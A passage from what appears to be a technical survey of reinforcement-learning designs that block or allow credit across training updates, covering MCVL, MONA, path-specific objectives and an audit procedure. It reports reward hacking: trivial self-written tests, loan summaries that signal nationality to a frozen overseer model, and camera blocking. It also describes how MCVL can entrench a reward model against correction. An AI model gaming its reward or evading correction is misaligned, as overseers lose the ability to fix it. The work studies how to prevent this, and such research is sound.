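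MeVa is far from practical for large models. Cooijmans and colleagues computed expected returns exactly and gave it access to its opponent's parameters. They name scaling to neural-network policies as the main weakness and suggest fingerprints as a remedy. They note that the method also applies to a single learner with a single objective, though all their experiments have two players.

### Tuning the learning algorithm by its later results

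Some methods use later updates to judge the settings of the learning algorithm. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) uses an outer learner to tune the discount factor and the parameter λ during training. The agent updates its policy on one batch of experience and then evaluates the new policy on the next. The outer learner changes the settings in the direction that would have made the new policy better. Changing the discount also changes the correct values, so the critic receives the current settings as an extra input.

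Setting the discount to zero doesn't reliably keep a learner myopic if an outer learner may change that setting. The outer learner evaluates the new policy with a separate reference discount. In the unit test with the previous action visible and an accurate critic, a reference discount above ½ would favour cooperation, so the outer learner would raise the inner discount. Xu and colleagues mention that the reference discount could be high enough to give weight to rewards many episodes ahead.

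Looking several updates ahead in this way takes a lot of computation, because the outer learner has to differentiate through each update. Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021) reduced this computation in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* by using another form of bootstrapping. The learner makes K updates and then L more, and the resulting policy serves as a target. The outer learner adjusts the settings so that the first K updates produce a policy closer to this target, without differentiating through the L additional updates.

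On 57 Atari games, the method's median score was about 610% of human performance with L = 4 and about 520% with L = 1, compared with about 350% for the earlier method it built on. The researchers attribute about 30% of the improvement to the longer horizon and the rest to other changes in how the outer learner measures progress. They used only three random seeds.

The outer learner in these experiments credits settings, such as the discount or the amount of exploration, rather than the individual actions that led to better updates. A setting can still change behaviour everywhere, so adjusting settings could make a system more far-sighted without crediting any single action for its effects after an update.

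### Checking each record before learning from it

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents MCVL, a method for reducing reward hacking, which means earning a high measured reward while failing at the intended task. MCVL is added to a learner that has a replay buffer. It forecasts updates to decide whether each new record may enter the buffer, and so which experience the learner trains on.

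The learner keeps a reward model, which predicts the reward for each state and action, and an ordinary action-value function Q. For each new record, MCVL does the following:

1. If the observed reward is close to the predicted one, it adds the record to the buffer without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the learner. It trains one on the existing buffer and the other on the buffer plus the new record, with the same number of updates.
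3. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states. Each policy's score is the sum of the discounted predicted rewards over n steps plus the discounted Q-value at the end. The reward model and Q stay frozen at their current values.
4. It accepts the record if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the other one. If not, it discards the record and resets the environment.

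The forecast has to cover many updates, typically 5,000 in the grid worlds. In tests, comparing the policy before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent hacking, because one update barely changes the policy. By the time the behaviour does change, Q and the reward model have already learned to favour it.

MCVL comes with a guarantee. Suppose each score is within ε of the policy's true expected return on the intended task. The difference between two scores can then be wrong by at most 2ε. MCVL therefore rejects any record that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. If the scoring runs use the true dynamics and average out randomness, the error is at most

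ε ≤ ε_R (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and of Q. With the usual grid-world settings, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, this is about 15.7 ε_R + 0.21 ε_Q. If ε_R is 0.01 and ε_Q is 0.5, ε is at most 0.26, and the guarantee covers changes in return larger than about 0.53. Nothing in the method ensures that the errors are this small.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with a flaw in its reward:

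| Task | Intended behaviour | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upward | Pressing a certain cell pays +5 but leads the agent to move the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | Crossing costs nothing when the supervisor is absent |
| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
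| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds and avoid delivering rocks | A switch makes rocks pay +10 instead of −1 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Holding the arm in a small region pays +50 |
| Ant | Walk forward | Hard ground contact at speed pays a bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Running with the front end very low pays a bonus |

Across ten random seeds, the learners without MCVL hacked the reward. Those with MCVL performed about as well on every task as learners trained on the true reward.

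MCVL needs initial data without any reward hacking. In the grid worlds, the data came from versions of the tasks without the flaw. For the robots, random behaviour was enough, because it rarely triggers the bonuses. Without training on such data, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner. In Box Moving, 300 steps of this training were enough for all seeds. The extra forecasts made training 1.8 times slower on Reacher, 3 times slower on Ant and 4.2 times slower on HalfCheetah. Nearly all the experiments used the true dynamics to run the forecast policies. A learned model of the environment worked in Box Moving, the only task where the researchers tried one. In Tomato Watering, MCVL worked only with a model that could distinguish the bucket's illusion from reality.

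A simpler method did nearly as well. It froze the reward model after the initial training, trained the policy on its predictions and accepted every record. This matched the learners trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so much of the protection may come from the trusted initial data. Forecasting clearly helped in Absent Supervisor, where the frozen reward model was inaccurate. Without the check, performance collapsed, and nine of ten seeds did worse than the worst seed trained on the true reward.

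### A defence against bad rewards, or against correction

MCVL can be seen as protection against corrupted rewards. If a robot's faulty sensor reports a huge reward for stamping on the ground, the robot shouldn't learn to stamp. MCVL can also be seen as a system that uses its present values to decide which updates to accept. Opryshko and colleagues present it as a practical form of "current utility optimization", an older idea in AI safety in which an agent pursues its current objective and is cautious about changing it.

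Both descriptions are accurate, because MCVL can't distinguish a corrupted reward from a corrected one. Suppose a support assistant's reward model predicts a score of 8 for long answers and 6 for short ones. The company then tells its raters to penalise long answers, which now score 5, while short ones score 7. The first long answer with a score of 5 triggers a check. The policy trained on this record switches to short answers, because their predicted score of 6 is now higher than the one for long answers. But the frozen reward model still gives long answers 8, so it scores the new policy lower and MCVL discards the record. The reward model is never trained on the new standard, and the assistant keeps writing long answers.

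The guarantee doesn't prevent this. Measured against the company's new standard, the reward model is wrong by 3 on long answers, so ε is 3 and the guarantee covers only improvements larger than 6, while switching to short answers is an improvement of 2. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences. All seven of their main tasks pair a good initial evaluator with a flawed later reward, so they don't test a flawed initial evaluator with a good later reward. Small changes may still get through, since MCVL accepts records with a reward close to the prediction. The company could therefore shift the standard gradually, but a slowly growing error could get through the same way.

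MCVL doesn't give the assistant's actions credit for preventing a correction. The underlying learner chooses actions as usual, and the forecasts are used only to select what enters the buffer. An agent that also used such forecasts to choose its actions could have a reason to avoid the raters, because its current reward model values staying uncorrected at 8 per answer and accepting the correction at 6.

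## Design choices that close or open the channels

An action can affect what happens after an update through the environment, stored data, the policy's parameters or the critic's parameters. Standard learners don't separately credit actions for steering the parameters, so most interventions change the environment or the target the learner computes from it. These interventions differ widely in how much useful learning they remove.

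### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy for the failures in their unit test. Several learners train at once, each in its own copy of the environment, and each moves to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates still gives up 1/2, but the next learner to arrive collects the gain of 1. If there are more copies than steps between rounds of population-based training, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

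Cooperation in the populations fell nearly to the level of plain REINFORCE, because the outer loop ranks learners against each other and a cooperator now raises a competitor's reward. However, populations of ten learners with copying after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Luck in the ranking may explain this, because the hidden state changes a learner's reward by 1, while the learner's own choice changes it by only 1/2. A ranking based on one step therefore depends heavily on what the previous occupant did.

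All the Q-learning runs also passed, because the hidden state now comes from another learner and is unrelated to the present action. If the other learners cooperate 86% of the time, cooperating earns an average reward of −0.14 and defecting earns 0.36.

Context swapping therefore blocks the environment route for each separate learner, but it doesn't remove the bias from stored data. Suppose all the learners cooperated 90% of the time last month and 10% now. Their pooled records have the same averages as the mixed buffer described earlier, so cooperating looks better again. Swapping also requires separate learners. If a company serves all its users with one model, every user's next conversation is with the same parameters, however the company assigns conversations.

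Swapping failed in the simulated news recommender. Each recommender has its own copy of a readership with ten types of reader. The copies start identical, but each recommender changes its own readers, so the best prediction in one copy is soon wrong in another. With population-based training, swapping made no clear difference to how fast or how far the readership shifted. It mainly slowed learning in the runs without population-based training.

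In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation with 100 random seeds. Swapping at first reduced the drift in readers' interests, because the recommenders learned more slowly. Later, the variety of readers made the recommenders more accurate, and interests drifted further than without swapping. The researchers also note that a learner eventually returns to each copy, so swapping only weakens the incentive.

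### Terminal flags, a zero discount and resets

The critic's one-step target is r + γ(1 − d)V(s′), where d is 1 if the step has a terminal flag. Three common settings each remove something different from it:

| Setting | Target at the end of a task | Learning that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal flag after each task | r | Anything that pays off in a later task |
| Discount of zero | r, as at every other step | The same, plus planning within a task |
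| Reset between tasks | r + γV(start), where the start doesn't depend on the agent's actions | Anything that relies on memory or a lasting relationship |

Suppose writing a note lowers the support assistant's current score by 0.2 and raises each of the next three by 0.3, a net gain of 0.7. With a discount of 0.9 per task and an accurate critic, the note's net credit is +0.53. With a terminal flag after each task, it is −0.2, so the assistant learns not to write notes. A discount of zero removes more of the learning signal. In a 20-step coding task where only the final test run gives a reward, the first 19 steps get none.

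Unlike a flag or a zero discount, a reset also removes the hidden state that causes errors in Q-learning and in training on mixed buffers. If every step of the unit test starts from a fresh coin flip, cooperating averages −0.5 and defecting averages 0, whichever policies produced the data. But developers can only reset what they control, such as a memory file, and not a user's memory of last week. None of the three settings stops an action from entering the buffer or changing the parameters.

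Setting the discount factor to zero isn't enough to make a system myopic. Q-learning, population-based training and unweighted old data can all still favour cooperation. An outer learner may also raise the discount factor, and the discount factor doesn't affect a delayed reward that developers attach to the original action.

Even a system that values only its present reward might reason its way to the same behaviour. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* imagines a button that adds 1 to the reward in this episode and subtracts 10 in the next. An agent that always presses earns −9 per episode, and one that never presses earns 0. An agent that knows its earlier versions reason as it does may treat its own choice as evidence about theirs and decide not to press. Uncertainty about the time could have a similar effect. If pressing subtracts 10 from the reward of every agent after step 1,000, an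 agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past that step has a reason not to press.

These are arguments about possible reasoning, without experiments. The concern is greatest for choices that never came up in training, because REINFORCE with a zero discount would penalise leaving the button alone if that choice did come up.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to keep long-term behaviour while cutting long-term rewards out of the target. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step earns

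r_MONA = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the ordinary reward for the step and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The program splits each rollout into one-step episodes, adds the approval and runs an ordinary policy gradient. This is equivalent to a terminal flag after every step plus an extra reward. It blocks credit through the environment and also stops the critic's forecasts from affecting the average update, since the critic serves only as a baseline.

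The method targets strategies that take several steps to exploit a flawed reward. In one experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they were varied. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it used a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

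In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made decisions from its own summaries. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model received +1 for matching the rewarded decision and −1 otherwise, so it could average at most 0.4 if it ignored nationality. Ordinary RL exceeded this limit. The model described the finances of English applicants more negatively than those of otherwise identical Welsh ones, and used the tone to decide. MONA reached roughly 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its results.

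In the third task, set on a small grid, the agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera with a box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the published PPO data. Ordinary PPO exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. MONA with ideal approval exploited it in none and did the intended task in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed the behaviour. The method therefore changes what training reinforces, as well as what the agent tries.

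All three tasks reset after each episode, so none of them directly tests effects across an update. The algorithm implies that the results extend to such effects, because a one-step target contains no later reward, whether or not an update comes in between. But MONA doesn't correct the averages in a mixed buffer.

The overseer's approval can make the learner account for long-term effects again. In the unit test, an overseer who expects cooperation to help the next step might give it an approval bonus of 0.8. Cooperating then scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 more than not cooperating, so a learner trained on single steps gives up immediate reward to benefit its later self. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected later return under the best policy, MONA finds the best long-term policy. The learner can therefore still make sacrifices for the future, but only those the overseer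 expects to be worthwhile.

The source of the forecast matters because an approval model that developers fit to recorded outcomes does the same job as a critic and can carry the same credit across updates. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task, computing approval by letting a frozen model make the decision and checking its reward. The trained model learned to signal nationality to the frozen one, and the exploit returned. They recommend that overseers judge whether a plan seems good without seeing its results.

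Heath tried approval from learned classifiers that predicted the chances of intended behaviour and of an exploit. The best run showed no exploits but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, which probably explains the low success rate. The short training also makes the absence of exploits only weak evidence of safety.

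MONA's main drawback is that it loses good strategies that an overseer wouldn't recognise, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that first looked like a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose failures they considered easier to detect and fix. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the overseer within a single step. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an AI that plans a novel full of propaganda. The overseer has to read the novel to judge its effects, but may be persuaded by reading it.

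### Rewards that ignore one part of the state

Terminal flags remove all later rewards, useful or not, whereas a path-specific objective removes only the part of an action's value that comes from influencing a chosen part of the state. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call such a part "delicate" if designers find it hard to say what it should be and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm, as with people's political beliefs. The learner calculates its reward as if its action had not affected how the delicate state develops.

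In a small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream, and a person is standing on the shorter of two paths. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but only if the agent first pushes the person into a river, which an ordinary agent does. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path, so the short path is worth nothing and it takes the long one. If the person has already fallen in for another reason, this agent takes the short path. It also doesn't try to keep the person in place.

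In the unit test, the previous action would be the delicate state. Defecting then scores 0.5 more than cooperating at any discount, whichever previous action the designers fix. If the designers also use that fixed value to recompute the rewards in an old buffer, the hidden state no longer distorts the averages. The method can therefore block both the environment route and the misleading correlation in stored data, but only for the part of the state the designers chose.

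Farquhar, Carey and Everitt applied this to the recommender by treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as acceptable to influence. When the outer loop ranked recommenders, it scored each one as if readers' interests had developed without its influence. The researchers tried three ways of estimating those interests: keeping the original interests, applying a simple rule for natural change, and simulating a random recommender. All three reduced the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended.

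Some drift remained because the simulated readers grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Removing an incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is reasonably robust against accidental influence. The method also needs a model of what would have happened otherwise. This was easy to compute in the simulation, but a company would have to estimate how a user would have rated Tuesday's answer after a different conversation on Monday. Experiments generally can't identify such effects over several steps without further assumptions.

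### A worked audit

Suppose the support assistant keeps a memory file for each user. Its developers update it every night with PPO, using half fresh conversations and half conversations from a 30-day buffer. They cap importance weights at 1. Every three months, they compare eight versions and keep the one with the best ratings. An auditor would check these settings first:

| Setting | What would let later effects count |
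|---|---|
| Next state after a conversation | The record points to the same user's next conversation |
| Terminal flag | The flag is missing, or the program bootstraps when a time limit ends the rollout |
| Discount | A reward one task later keeps a substantial weight |
| Critic's input | The critic sees the memory file or the user's history |
| Importance weights | The program lacks the original probabilities, or the cap is too low |
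| Buffer selection | The buffer keeps mostly successful conversations |
| Rating window | A rating can attach to an answer from several updates earlier |
| Choice among versions | Each version has served the same users for weeks before the comparison |

An auditor can run one check without training a model, by giving the critic the same opening message twice, once with a useful memory file and once with an empty one. Suppose the critic's estimates are 0.7 and 0.5. If the program links successive tasks with a discount of 0.9, writing the useful file adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 in credit. Training then favours writing the file if doing so lowers the current score by less than 0.18.

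The auditor can then run the unit test in a copy of the real training program, with simulated users. In each task, the model chooses between two neutrally named options. One lowers the current score by 0.5 and raises the same user's next score by 1, and an update takes place between the two tasks. For a policy that starts out choosing each option half the time, the earlier calculations predict:

| Condition | Lead of the costly option | Expected first change |
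|---|---|---|
| Previous choice visible, tasks linked, discount 0.9, fresh data | +0.40 | Toward it |
| The same with a terminal flag after each task | −0.50 | Away from it |
| Previous choice hidden, terminal flag, fresh data | −0.50 | Away from it |
| Hidden, flag, equal data from 90% and 10% policies, no weights | +0.14 | Toward it |
| The same with weights capped at 1 | +0.04 | Slightly toward it |
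| The same with exact weights | −0.50 | Away from it |

The first row assumes that the critic has already learned the values. The test also needs two controls. In one, both tasks belong to the same rollout, with no flag between them. If the model doesn't learn to choose the option with lower immediate reward, the test isn't sensitive enough. In the other, the benefit goes to a randomly chosen user. If the model still prefers that option, it may just have a habit of choosing it.

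The auditor needs several runs from both cooperative and uncooperative starting policies, because the Q-learner failed in only 10 of 30 runs even with a favourable start. At that failure rate, five runs would all pass 13% of the time, and ten would all pass 2% of the time. The auditor should also record the share of costly choices throughout training, since a learner that keeps switching can look harmless at the end.

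Varying the benefit gives a rough measure of how much credit crosses the update. If the model starts to favour the option that gives up immediate reward only when the benefit reaches 2, a reward one update later has about a quarter of the weight of an immediate one. The auditor should repeat the test with longer delays, because a pass at one delay doesn't rule out credit at others.

The right fix depends on which condition fails. If only the old data causes the problem, the developers can store the original probabilities, raise the cap or delete older records. If the critic links successive tasks, a flag would stop the assistant from learning to manage users' moods for later ratings, but also from learning to write useful notes. The developers could add the flag and have an overseer who doesn't see the later scores rate each note when the assistant writes it.
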